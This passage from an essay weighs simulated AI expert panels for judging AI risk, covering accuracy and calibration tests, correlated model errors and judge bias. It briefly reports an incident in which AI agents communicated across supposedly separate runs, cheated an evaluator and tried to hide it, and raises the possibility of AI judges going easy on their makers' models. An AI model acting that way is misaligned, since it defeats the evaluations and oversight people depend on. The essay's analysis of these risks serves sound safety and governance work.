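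The accuracy tests used a single round with five simulated experts. Lorenz and Fritz took published results from three tests of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true success rates ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error from 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Both models are about a year old or more, so current ones may do better.

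The correlations are impressive, though much of one comes from easy distinctions between types of task. On BountyBench, which has three types, predicting the average for each type already gave a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panel's correlation averaged 0.71. On two of the tests, the correlation turned negative when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and of the test. The panel was therefore relying on information about particular AI systems, and it will have much less information about a new one. Its largest error on one test came when the hidden agent was better than every agent it had been shown. A panel ruling on a trigger will often face this problem, because the model under review may be the strongest yet.

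The ranges were much worse than the estimates, containing the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading them as confidence intervals, because the simulated experts gave plausible ranges without stating a confidence level. If they had been 90 per cent ranges, their calibration scores under the classical model would have varied widely. With 20 questions and the misses split evenly above and below the ranges, the score would be 0.62 if 16 ranges contained the true value and about 0.000001 if 8 did.

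Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, including the one on ice sheets. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities, and differed most on distant forecasts and counts with no upper limit. Fritz co-wrote one of the human studies, SaferAI's ransomware exercise, so that comparison is not fully independent.

SaferAI's own comparison is less encouraging. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts closely matched the nine human ones on the probability that each step of an attack would succeed, but often predicted a much smaller effect from AI on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their estimates of total risk were therefore lower, and the gap widened as the hypothetical AI grew more capable. Their estimates were also less uncertain, especially at high levels of capability. Nobody knows which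 group was closer to the truth, but a panel that gives lower and more confident estimates will order fewer halts, and the two groups' estimates differed most for the models of greatest concern.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tested a simpler relative of Cooke's performance-weighting method on language models, using the general-knowledge test MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro. The researchers used a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights and the rest to test the results. Each model's weight was proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it had given to correct answers. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent scores 0.9. If it gives one right answer in ten only 0.1 per cent, that confident mistake lowers its score to 0.46 and roughly halves its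 weight.

With three leading models of similar ability, the weights hardly mattered. The weighted panel got 94.0 per cent of MMLU right, and a majority vote got 94.2. In a mixed panel of seven, the weighted panel got 87.8 per cent of MMLU-Pro right, compared with 83.8 for equal weights, but the best single model got 88.0. Weighting mostly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's score. The best model gave wrong answers with over 70 per cent confidence more often than the weighted panel did (3.3 per cent of answers, against 1.8), but equal weights cut these errors just as much, so the gain came from pooling the models' answers.

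### Shared errors and interested judges

Calibration questions can identify a model that makes more mistakes than the others, but they can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

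This greatly limits what a larger panel can add. If the errors in n estimates are equally large and any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent estimates. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, nine simulated experts are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 1.25. Different backgrounds written into the prompts may lower the correlation somewhat, but the simulated experts all still draw on the same training. Human experts share errors too, as when they read the same misleading file, but their errors are probably less correlated because they are not copies of one person.

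The second objection is that AI systems would be helping to judge AI systems. A company's model might be biased towards that company's products, or be less likely to flag behaviour that its own training encouraged. Using models from several companies would help with the first problem, but all of those companies have a commercial interest in the ruling. An organiser also cannot assume that AI agents will work separately and report honestly. In the incident that the UN panel studied, agents communicated across runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Simulated experts that only answer questions have far fewer opportunities to do this than agents with network access, but an organiser should still isolate them and keep complete logs.

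A simulated panel also gives its organiser a new way to influence the ruling. The organiser can run it fifty times with slightly different wording and publish only the run that gave the preferred ruling, whereas a human panel answers once. To prevent this, the panel's rules would have to fix the models, prompts and number of runs in advance, and require the organiser to release every result.

A safer use of simulated experts is to rehearse the human panel. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of ransomware, the simulated experts' estimates differed systematically from the humans'. Their written reasons showed that one question was ambiguous about which conditions the experts should assume. With clearer wording, the estimates became consistent. An organiser who rehearses the day before the human experts meet could catch an ambiguous question that would otherwise waste a round.
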